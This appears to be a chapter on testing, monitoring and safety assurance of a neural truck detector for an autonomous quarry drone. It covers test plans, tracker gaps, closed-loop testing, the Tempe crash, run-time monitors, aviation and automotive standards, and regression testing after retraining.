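Testers need a separate list of possible failures for each design. A two-stage detector can't detect a truck that all its proposed regions miss, so testers should check the proposals separately. A transformer detector such as Deformable DETR compares features across the whole image and fills a fixed number of output slots. It learns to use one slot per object, so it doesn't need non-maximum suppression (NMS).

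| Test | Single-stage with NMS | Two-stage | NMS-free transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel shifts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trucks sharing a grid cell | Yes | Replaced by a check that a region covers every truck | Drops out |
| NMS deleting a neighbour | Yes | Yes | Drops out |
| Timing NMS with the maximum number of boxes | Yes | Yes, with the number of regions | Drops out |
| Two boxes for one truck | Checked with the NMS properties | Checked with the NMS properties | Added, because no later step deletes duplicates |
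| More trucks than output slots | Only if the program limits its output | Only if the program limits its output | Added |
| New backgrounds, patches, planted marks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Detectors that don't use the usual NMS still have other weaknesses. CenterNet, which replaces it with a simpler step, had the largest gap in the shift tests. In Zlotnikov and colleagues' background tests, misses rose by 90% to 184% for the three transformers, 159% for YOLO26 and 227% for Faster R-CNN. When Zheng and colleagues attacked undefended detectors with patches, Deformable DETR had the lowest score, 4.6, and YOLOv7 the highest, 65.1. CenterNet, which is convolutional, had the second-lowest score, 14.7, so the design alone doesn't explain the differences.

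Transformers are also harder to protect with LipSSD's method. Lébé and colleagues left them out because limiting the Lipschitz constant of self-attention, the central operation in a transformer, is still an open problem.

### The drone's test plan

Running more tests raises the chance that a good detector fails at least one. A detector with a recall of 0.999 has only a 41% chance of passing three tests of 299 trucks each if no misses are allowed. With 473 trucks and one miss allowed in each test, its chance of passing all three is 77%. The plan therefore uses the 473-truck test for failures that could hide a truck from the planner. The shift and heading tests can share the same photographs.

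| Weakness | Test | Pass criterion | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar ground | Photograph trucks on ground that the training set lacked | At most one miss | 473 trucks |
| Small trucks | Fly at 120 metres over single trucks and close pairs | At most one miss | 473 trucks |
| One-pixel shifts | Shift each truck through 1,024 positions | At most one truck missed in over 10% of positions | 473 trucks |
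| Truck heading | Turn each frame by 90, 180 and 270 degrees | At most one truck lost in any turn | 473 trucks |
| Texture | Photograph trucks under tarpaulins, and painted panels | At most one truck missed and no panel reported | 93 trucks, 59 panels |
| Planted mark | Review random training images | A label or a written reason for every visible truck | 1,000 images |
| NMS overload | Time 8,400 boxes without overlap on a hot chip | Every frame done within 100 ms | 1,000 runs |
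| Adversarial patch | Fly two patterns and an ordinary sheet through 48 conditions | No condition where the detector finds the truck with the sheet but not with a pattern | 144 passes |
| Crowding | Photograph rows of long trucks at several headings | A reported truck within 3 metres of every deleted one | 59 rows |
| Overconfident scores | Compare scores with the share of boxes that are right | Difference of at most 0.05 in each group | 1,200 boxes |
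| Planner: estimate too high | Compare with a backward search | No cell above its true cost | 1,000 maps |
| Planner: stale map | Move a truck after its last detection | No reliance on positions over 2 seconds old | Ages of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 seconds |
| Planner: repeated replanning | Make a truck appear and disappear for a minute | Drone reaches the goal | 20 maps |
| Controller: delay and motor limits | Simulate delays of 0 to 3 steps and errors of 1 to 15 metres | Error falls below 0.1 metres, or the drone reports a fault | 60 runs |

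## Testing the detector inside the vehicle and watching it in operation

The drone could pass every test in this plan and still fly too low over a truck. Most of the tests check one program at a time, but in flight each program's input includes the errors of the one before it. The harm from missing a truck depends on how long the detector misses it, where the drone is heading and what the other programs do in the meantime.

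### Misses in a row

A tracker sits between the drone's detector and its planner. It links the detections of one truck from frame to frame, and when the detector misses the truck, it estimates where the truck is from its last position and speed. The tracker might, for example, drop a truck from the map after five misses in a row, which is half a second at ten frames per second.

Suppose the detector finds a truck in 90% of frames. If misses are independent, the probability that it misses the truck in five given consecutive frames is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. But misses in video usually cluster. If the detector misses the truck in 80% of the frames that follow a miss, recall per frame can still be 0.9, but the probability of five consecutive misses rises to 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.041.

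| Misses in a row | Probability if independent | Probability if misses cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.013 |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0014 |

If the misses were independent, the detector would miss the truck in at least five frames in a row in one 20-frame pass out of 6,900. If they clustered like this, that would happen in about one pass out of six. Testers should therefore measure the runs of missed frames in real recordings instead of calculating them from recall.

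They also need to know how long a gap must be to cause harm. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car's tracker loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the drone's tracker loses a truck 15 metres away and the drone flies straight towards it at 10 metres per second, the drone is above the cab after 15 more frames.

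A brief loss of detection can lead to a collision even after the object is detected again. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from a car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braking started an average of 0.6 seconds late.

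Some misses are harmless. *The missing link* (2021) proposes that a safety argument for a perception component should consider only hazardous errors, such as missed vehicles within 20 metres of the car. For the drone, the hazardous errors are missed trucks near the planned route, so which misses are hazardous depends on the planner.

A false detection can also cause trouble. Suppose the shortest route runs through a 25-metre-wide gap between a cliff and a conveyor, and the detector reports a rock in the middle of the gap as a truck. The planner blocks 15 metres on every side of the rock, which closes the gap, and A* correctly returns the next-best route. That route crosses the loading area, where most of the real trucks are, so the detector has more chances to miss one.

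The driving program can be a greater risk than the detector. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calculates accident risk from failures of both perception and the driving program. The driving program's failure rate had by far the largest effect on that risk, but this was because perception failures were rare in the model.

### What a tracker absorbs and what it adds

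In *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested how detector errors affect a complete tracking system. The system follows vehicles in aerial video that covers about 35 square kilometres at 1.25 frames per second. Each vehicle is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. Two convolutional networks find the vehicles, and a Kalman filter tracks them.

A Kalman filter predicts a vehicle's next position from its estimated position and speed, then corrects the estimate with the nearest detection. It accepts a detection only inside a search window, which grows as the prediction becomes less certain. Suppose the drone's tracker estimates a truck's position with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and its speed with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. After t seconds without a detection, the standard deviation of the position is √(0.5² + t²). If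 the window extends two standard deviations, its radius is 1.4 metres after half a second and 4.1 metres after two seconds. By then it can include another truck parked 3 metres away, so letting the tracker bridge longer gaps creates a new kind of error, in which it follows the wrong truck.

Sun and colleagues used DeepConcolic, a tool based on the network version of MC/DC, to alter one to four successive frames so that the networks missed the vehicle. Some tracks drifted off the original path and then returned, so the rest of the system had compensated for the error. In one case, altering frames 5 and 6 disrupted the track more than altering frames 11 and 12.

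In another case, altering frames 9 and 10 moved the track further from the original than altering frames 9, 10 and 11. The outcome may depend on which other vehicles are inside the search window when detections resume. Sun and colleagues present individual tracks without failure rates, so their results don't show how common either effect is. But even one case shows that the longest gap isn't always the worst, so testers have to try gaps of different lengths at different moments.

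### Recorded images and closed loops

In an offline test, the detector processes a fixed set of images. In a closed-loop test, also called an online test, the detector's output moves the vehicle, and the vehicle's new position determines the next image the camera captures.

Haq and colleagues compared offline and closed-loop testing on three networks that steer a car, using the same 90 simulated scenarios for both. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and in the closed loop if the car stayed within about 1 metre of the centre of its lane.

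| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests gave different results in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios. Together, the networks failed 224 closed-loop runs, and the offline test caught only 74 of these failures. In one scenario, every steering error was below 1°, but the errors added up until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

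Only two runs failed offline and passed in the closed loop, and in both the road was too short for the car to drift far enough to fail. Offline results were therefore good grounds for rejecting a network but poor grounds for accepting one. Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which testers could skip the closed loop, since one simulation could take up to 30 minutes. The rules they found were at most 71% accurate at predicting whether the two tests would agree.

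These percentages depend on the chosen limits, and they probably don't apply to detectors, because a steering network's errors move the car directly, whereas the drone's planner plans a new route from the latest map. But the drone has feedback loops too. If a late detection makes it turn sharply, the camera tilts beyond the 5° in its ODD. The detector may then miss the next truck, and the drone has to turn sharply again. Recorded flights don't contain those images unless the drone made the same mistake while recording.

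A closed-loop test for the drone has five steps:

1. Place trucks, weather and a destination in a simulator.
2. Generate the camera image for the drone's current position and tilt.
3. Run the real detector, tracker, planner and controller on the drone's own computer.
4. Move the simulated drone accordingly, and return to step 2 ten times per simulated second.
5. At the end of the flight, record the smallest distance to any truck.

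Testers can also skip the images and give the tracker the true boxes, removing them for 1 to 30 frames at different moments. This test is fast and doesn't depend on realistic images of gravel. If the drone keeps its distance only when gaps last 12 frames or fewer, but the detector's gaps in real recordings last up to 15, the system isn't safe enough, even if the detector's recall is high.

### The Tempe crash

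On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
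| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along that lane and not moving in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether it found an object. The classifications came from radar and lidar (a laser scanner), not from a camera detector, but the same failure can occur with any sensor.

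The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, which would have shown that the woman was walking across the road.

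Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More precisely, according to the NTSB, the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it continuously classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

The NTSB's figures allow an estimate of when the car could still have stopped. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on braking. It was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact but only 28 metres away one second later, so a correct prediction at the earlier moment would have left just enough room.

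A simple test of the prediction software could have exposed the fault without any images. The tester would feed the software the positions of an object crossing the road at walking pace, change the object's label every few frames, and check that the predicted path still crossed the car's lane. Driving towards a dummy with a bicycle might also have revealed the fault, but only if the labels changed during the test. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes.

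The drone's detector has only one class, so its labels can't change. If the quarry adds diggers as a second class, the testers should run this test on the tracker.

Other safeguards failed as well. When the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking down until about one second before the crash.

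### Simple monitors for the drone

A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the vehicle can trust the detector. EASA's guidance, as Valentin and colleagues describe it, names three things to monitor: the network's input, its output and its internal representation of the scene. The drone could use these four monitors:

| Monitor | Catches | Misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
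| Average brightness outside 60 to 200 | Dusk, a covered lens | An unfamiliar truck in good light | Bright sand |
| Unit outputs far from those of all training images | Snow, new kinds of ground | Errors on familiar-looking images | A harmless new road surface |
| Box shorter than 5 metres or longer than 20 metres on the ground | Rocks and buildings reported as trucks | Every missed truck | A half-hidden truck |
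| Rangefinder measures an object over 2 metres high where the detector reports nothing | Missed trucks directly below | Trucks to the side, dust that blinds both sensors | A rock pile |

Neither a monitor that checks boxes nor a conformal margin can find a truck that the detector didn't draw a box around. The frame-to-frame check for recorded video also works in flight, but it detects a missed truck only if the detector has found that truck before. Only the rangefinder gives independent evidence of a truck that the camera never showed clearly.

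Even a low rate of false alarms can interrupt much of a flight, because the monitor checks 36,000 frames per hour. If it raises a false alarm on one frame in 1,000 and each alarm makes the drone climb and hover for 30 seconds, the drone spends 18 minutes of every hour hovering. Requiring three alarms in a row before the drone reacts would reduce these interruptions, but it would also delay the response to a real fault, and it helps less if the false alarms cluster.

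### Checking a runway against its known shape

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses the fixed shape of a runway to check a network's output. The network finds the runway's four corners in the image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. The program works out the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that position and orientation. A corner that is far from its expected place, relative to its standard deviation, indicates an error. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar method to detect a faulty satellite signal.

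The test value S is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its variance, after a correction for the fit. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation use up six, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the standard deviations are right and the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of a false alarm at a limit s is

P(S > s) = e^(−s/2)

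With s = 27.6, the probability of a false alarm is one in a million per image, or about one false alarm in nine hours at 30 images per second. But if the true standard deviations are 20% larger than the predicted ones, S is 1.44 times too large on average, and the same limit gives about seven false alarms per hour. An error of this size in the standard deviations is realistic, since Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing their network's slightly overconfident ones by about 20%.

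They tested the monitor on errors like one the network had made, in which it placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. When they introduced this error into all their validation images, the test values were clearly separate from the normal ones. They don't report a false-alarm rate or results for smaller errors.

The monitor misses errors that are consistent with each other. If the network shifts all four corners in a way that matches a different aircraft position, the monitor finds a perfect fit and raises no alarm. The method also requires an object with known dimensions, so it suits runways much better than trucks.

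### Monitoring the network's internal patterns

A network can also give a confident, geometrically consistent answer for an image that doesn't contain what it needs. In their 2026 study of a runway network, Valentin and colleagues built a monitor from the 512 internal patterns they had identified. The monitor treats the network as untrustworthy by default, and its confidence that the image contains a runway rises with each active pattern on a list of about 34. The researchers had classed 78% of the listed patterns as content rather than style.

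The monitor's area under the ROC curve was 0.96 on image sections with and without a runway, which means that it ranked a randomly chosen section with a runway above a randomly chosen one without a runway 96% of the time. This figure doesn't determine the false-alarm rate, which depends on where the engineers set the alarm threshold.

The experiment also didn't test recognising when the network has misplaced a visible runway, which is harder than recognising that an image contains no runway. The drone has a further problem because many of its images contain no trucks, whereas a landing aircraft's images should all contain a runway. A lack of truck patterns could therefore mean that the ground is empty or that the network has missed a truck.

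### Safety nets and fallbacks

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that corrects every known error in networks that produce advice for pilots on avoiding another aircraft. The correct advice is in a lookup table too large for current aircraft computers, so engineers train a small network to reproduce it. They then run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a smaller table, the safety net. In flight, the program checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the situation isn't in it.

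In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the table. With the safety net, it was correct for every entry and used far less memory than the original table. This monitor has no false alarms because it returns the right advice instead of a warning. It needs extra memory and time for a lookup.

The guarantee covers only the grid of situations in the original table, not the values between grid points. It also doesn't help if the sensors report the other aircraft in the wrong place. The drone's detector can't have the same guarantee, because nobody can list every possible image with its correct boxes.

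The drone can have a simple fallback in which it climbs to a safe height and hovers when a monitor raises an alarm. Engineers can specify and test this manoeuvre as they would conventional code. They should trigger it at many points along the route, including under the conveyor, where climbing is dangerous, and with a nearly empty battery. The fallback still depends on the alarm coming early enough.

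### Monitors need testing too

A monitor that is a trained network can fail for the same reasons as the detector. It needs its own requirements for missed faults and false alarms, test images not used in its training, and tests with altered images. Valentin and colleagues warn that predicted uncertainties may be wrong on images unlike the training data, which is when the drone needs them.

Testers also have to measure the monitor on the detector's actual misses. If the monitor is required to catch 90% of them, showing this at 95% confidence takes 29 independent misses, all of which the monitor must catch. If the detector misses one truck in 100, testers need about 2,900 trucks to get that many misses. They can create more by adding artificial dust, but the result applies only to misses caused by artificial dust.

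## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, and what to repeat after retraining

The quarry's testers now have recall figures, unit tests, a proof about the planner, simulated flights and results for the monitors. None of these alone shows that the drone is safe enough to fly over occupied trucks. Engineers combine such results in an assurance case, a document that states a safety claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. Reviewers can then look for gaps in the argument as well as errors in the tests.

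### An assurance case for the drone

The drone's main claim could be that, within its ODD, it makes at most one low pass over an occupied cab in 20,000 flights. The argument is the hazard calculation behind the recall requirement, which works only if six smaller claims are true:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The drone runs the same detector that the testers tested | Back-to-back tests on the drone's chip, checksum of the weights file | Someone changes a setting later |
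| The detector misses at most 1% of trucks | At most one miss among 473 randomly chosen trucks | The sample may lack a kind of truck |
| The rangefinder fails at most once in 1,000 cases | 2,995 trials without a failure | The trials may not cover every surface |
| **Weakest link:** the detector and the rangefinder fail independently | Test flights through dust | Shared causes that nobody has thought of |
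| The route stays 12 metres from every reported truck | Proof for A*, tests of its code | Trucks move |
| The drone stays within its ODD or climbs when it leaves it | Tests of the monitors and the fallback | Some conditions have no monitor |

A reviewer who is 95% sure of each claim, with unrelated doubts about each, is only about 74% sure that all six are true.

The independence claim is the weakest because a small error in it has a large effect. If dust blinds both sensors on one pass in 1,000, the drone makes a low pass about once in 200 flights. A detector that missed only one truck in 1,000 would barely change this figure. The engineers should change the system instead of improving the detector, for example by having each truck broadcast its satellite position, which dust doesn't affect.

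People who write an assurance case tend to look for evidence that supports it. A second team should therefore list reasons why each claim might be false. The engineers then answer each reason or record it as a risk that the quarry accepts.

### A worked argument for a runway camera

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, developed such an argument for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The argument has to establish three properties:

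- Intent: the written requirements match what people want the system to do.
- Correctness: the system meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: nothing in the system beyond what the requirements call for does unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could cause harm and require a safeguard for each, either in the network's requirements or in those of the program that uses its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure when the three cameras' results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

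They concede that it is hard to prove such a list is complete. The example safeguard also works only when the results disagree. If all three cameras use the same trained network, fog could cause the same error in all three.

The study, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored but did not adopt as policy, outlines an argument but does not complete it. The example network learned from simulated images of one runway, and its squared error at night was four to six times that in the other conditions. An engineer would have to supply evidence for every step before using the argument for a real aircraft.

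### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Besides test results, aviation regulators want evidence about how engineers developed a product. For learned components, EASA calls this learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as all the actions that give sufficient confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component performs as required.

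Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. EASA adds a second V for training, which makes a W. For the drone's detector, the steps would be:

1. **Requirements and architecture.** The engineers write the recall requirement and the ODD, and decide which tasks belong to the detector and which to the rangefinder.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label images, check that the images cover the ODD, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
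3. **Learning process management.** They choose the network, the loss and the accuracy targets before training starts.
4. **Training.** They train several versions and use the validation set to choose one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They freeze the weights and run the chosen version on the test set.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the network to the 8-bit form that the drone's chip needs.
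7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They test the converted network on that chip, then together with the camera and the planner.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** People who did not do the work check that the engineers handled the data correctly throughout.
9. **Requirements verification.** The engineers check the finished component against every requirement from the first step.

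Testing before and after conversion helps engineers locate faults. If the detector misses dusty trucks before conversion, the likely cause is the data or the training. If it misses them only afterwards, the engineers should check the conversion.

The process makes certain oversights less likely, such as reusing training data for testing. But engineers still have to decide how to do each step. Werner and colleagues note that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. Two companies could therefore follow all nine steps and produce evidence of very different quality. Learned components also have no long service record to show how much the process reduces failures.

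### What regulators had in place by October 2026

The EASA concept paper that describes learning assurance is guidance. EASA intends it to give companies early notice of what the agency may expect, and doesn't regard it as definitive. It can still become binding for a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, requires an applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper, which covers only systems that assist a person. EASA wrote the special condition after a company proposed to build a neural network into an aircraft system. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has published the text of the special condition under its own cover.

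EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of draft specifications that responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the draft covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

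EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026. It adds advanced automation (Level 3), in which the person may be remote or absent, and reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results. The comment period ended on 12 August. A drone that flies its own route with little or no human intervention would probably be Level 3, where EASA's guidance is least settled.

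The industry standard for learned components is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft, which covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in operation. Developers can't use it if the hazard assessment requires a design assurance level (DAL) above C. A camera that detects other aircraft would normally need DAL B if its silent failure counts as hazardous, so it would be outside the standard unless a second system shared the task.

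A first ballot on the standard produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. In October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Its supporting documents, including worked examples, are due in mid-2027.

The United States has no equivalent set of rules. The FAA (2024) roadmap favours using existing regulations as far as possible and learning from experience step by step. An FAA report of June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, reviews ways to test learned components and monitor them in flight, and recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. Work on it ended in 2024, so the report is better evidence of a long-standing gap than of the latest methods.

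### The runway sign classifier

A group at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center has tried to satisfy the existing software standard, DO-178C. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, began with DAL D, the level for functions whose failure has only minor effects. They treated the trained network as the low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers write the code. Nobody can trace a network's weights to its top-level requirements, but DO-178C doesn't require this at DAL D. They concluded that a learned component can meet all the DAL D objectives, which is possible partly because DO-178C requires less at that level.

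In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) then attempted DAL C. Their system recognises airport signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis. It could warn the pilots or brake if the aircraft is about to pass a holding position without permission.

The system has two networks that differ in as many ways as practical. The first is YOLOv2, written in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The second is Faster R-CNN, written in Python by a different person and trained on images from the X-Plane simulator. A monitor passes on the first network's output only if both networks name the same sign and their boxes have an IoU of at least 0.32. Each network therefore needs only DAL D, although the whole system needs DAL C.

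The group also traced data instead of weights, tagging each image with the requirements it helps to cover, such as an airport, a type of weather or a time of day. A program then counted the images for each requirement. One set has 552 images, but the four weather tags cover only 480, so 72 apparently have no weather tag. Only 48 show snow. Even if all 48 were test images and the network recognised every sign, the test would show only that recall in snow is at least 0.94, at 95% confidence.

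Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that DAL C adds or changes. They report meeting 14 directly and covering four by testing the network model instead of the final code on its target computer. They use the two-network design to justify the other five, because they found no useful way to trace a network's weights or measure how well tests cover them. However, their detailed analysis supports this justification for only four. For the fifth, which concerns how program parts exchange data and control each other, they recommend conventional methods and leave that work out of the study.

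The argument for those objectives depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake, but the study doesn't measure how often they do. Both sets of images come from simulators and follow the same list of airports and conditions. A problem missing from that list could therefore affect both networks, and if both miss a sign, the monitor has no conflicting boxes to compare.

The IoU limit of 0.32 is also too low to rule out large errors. Dmitriev and colleagues chose it to keep the system available more than 95% of the time and did not base it on the size of error that would be dangerous. For the drone, two boxes around an 8-metre truck could be offset by 4 metres and still pass, although the planner can tolerate only 3 metres. The curve they fitted to their results suggests that a limit of about 0.39 would still have kept the system available 95% of the time.

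The study shows that engineers can organise most of the evidence that DO-178C requires, but no authority certified the system, and it ran only on simulated images. A real approval would also need photographs from airports, tests on the final hardware and a count of the errors that both networks share.

### Road vehicles

Car makers separate two causes of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in low sun. The Tempe crash is an example of the second kind, because the sensors detected the woman but the software predicted her path wrongly.

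ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers test known hazards directly and use varied driving and simulation to look for unknown ones. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and must justify them. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from December 2024, extends this approach to AI components and covers data, testing, monitoring after release and the assurance argument.

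A detector's developer would do much the same work under the aviation and car documents, but the starting points differ. The aviation approach starts with the harm that a failure could cause, while ISO 21448 starts with the situations in which the system could be inadequate. Neither sets a universal pass mark for recall, but the drone's engineers can use the aviation approach to decide how strong the evidence must be and ISO 21448 to look for conditions they have missed, such as dust.

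### Defence: the argument over speed

The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing before use. It also requires regression tests after later changes, to check that what worked before still works. New operating states need their own tests.

In January 2026 the department adopted a strategy to speed up its use of AI. According to War on the Rocks, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The board can't waive the operational tests that US law requires before a major weapon goes into full production. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so the board appears able to waive the tests that the directive requires.

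There is a reasonable case for approving systems faster. Approval to connect a system to a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while developers of general-purpose models release updates every few weeks or months, so a model may be out of date before anyone can use it. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) adds that China's military has been working to integrate such models into its command and intelligence systems. Delay is also a problem for a detector, because if an opponent repaints its vehicles, the old weights may miss them until engineers retrain the network.

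Critics object that the department has reduced its capacity to test while increasing its use of AI. The War on the Rocks article reports that the office for operational testing lost about half its staff in 2025 and later dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that such cuts make it harder to ensure that weapons that use AI will work as promised without excessive harm to civilians. Moving quickly can also be self-defeating, because operators may stop using a system if it fails in ways nobody warned them about.

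The latest public accuracy figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main program for finding objects in imagery, are from 2024. In tests by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts identified 84%. These overall percentages don't show which objects each one missed, or how well analysts did with Maven's help. In March 2026, the Pentagon asked companies for a system that could measure the second of these. Peck reports in Military Times that the system should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, including under poor network conditions and under attack.

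General-purpose language models add to the problem because developers did not build them for one fixed task. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that such models helped identify and rank targets in Iran, and that their adoption has far outpaced the ability to test them. A truck detector's recall provides no evidence about a language model that ranks targets.

The two sides disagree more about delays than about automated tests. Rerunning a detector on stored images takes hours, while approvals take months. Waiving the rerun would save little time and remove one of the easiest ways to find a new fault.

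Field trials take longer than tests on stored images, but they provide evidence those tests can't. The US Army has used soldiers' feedback to adapt target-recognition software for drones, and ExecutiveGov reports that the Army plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground.

### How a better recall can hide new misses

Suppose the quarry's engineers retrain an early version of the drone's detector with more pictures of yellow trucks. On the same 10,000 test trucks, recall rises from 96% to 97%, but the new version misses 150 trucks that the old one found. The old version found 9,600 trucks and the new one finds 9,700. To end up 100 ahead after losing 150, the new version must have gained 250:

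| | New version finds | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found | 9,450 | 150 |
| Old version missed | 250 | 150 |

The testers first check whether the improvement could be due to chance. Only the 400 trucks on which the versions differ can show which one is better. If the versions were equally good, each of these trucks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the testers would expect 200 gains, with a standard deviation of √400 / 2 = 10. The actual number, 250, is five standard deviations higher, so the improvement is almost certainly real for this mix of trucks, provided that the trucks are independent.

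The improvement may not hold in every condition. Here is one way the same 400 changes could be distributed:

| Condition | Trucks | Lost | Gained | Old recall | New recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow trucks, sun not low | 500 | 5 | 175 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| All trucks, low sun | 500 | 90 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| All other trucks | 9,000 | 55 | 70 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The new version is much better with yellow trucks but much worse in low sun. If the quarry flies only in the late afternoon, the hazard calculation gives one low pass in about 950 flights with the new version, compared with one in 5,000 with the old one. The engineers should reject the new version for those flights, despite its higher overall recall.

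Any retraining causes some changes because the weights start from different random values. The engineers can measure this effect by training the network again on the old images with a new random start. If this network also loses about 150 trucks, spread over all conditions, the total is not a warning sign, but 90 losses in low sun would still be.

The engineers could also run both versions and report every truck that either one finds. Together the two versions miss 150 of the 10,000 trucks, which gives a recall of 98.5%, still below the drone's requirement of 99%. Running both also produces more false alarms and takes about twice the computing time, and the combination needs its own tests.

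### Which tests to repeat

A test result remains valid only while everything it depends on stays the same. Retraining changes the weights, so engineers have to repeat every test whose result depends on the weights. They can keep results that depend only on unchanged code or hardware.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of IoU, NMS, coordinate mapping, A* and the controller | Still valid if the code is unchanged, but cheap enough to rerun automatically |
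| Checks of labels, duplicates and planted marks | Repeat for all new or changed training data, and compare the new images with the test set |
| Recall and false alarms | Repeat on images that the developers have not seen |
| Comparison of old and new versions | List every lost truck and count losses in each condition |
| Confidence threshold, calibration and box margins | Calculate again |
| Corruptions, pixel shifts, rotations and new backgrounds | Rerun on the stored images |
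| Robustness proofs | Prove again for the new weights |
| Conversion to 8-bit numbers | Convert again and repeat the back-to-back test on the drone's chip |
| Worst-case NMS timing | Still valid if the code, chip and number of candidates are unchanged |
| Adversarial patches | Repeat the old patterns and design new ones against the new weights |
| Brightness monitor and rangefinder | Individual tests still valid, but measure again how many of the detector's misses they catch |
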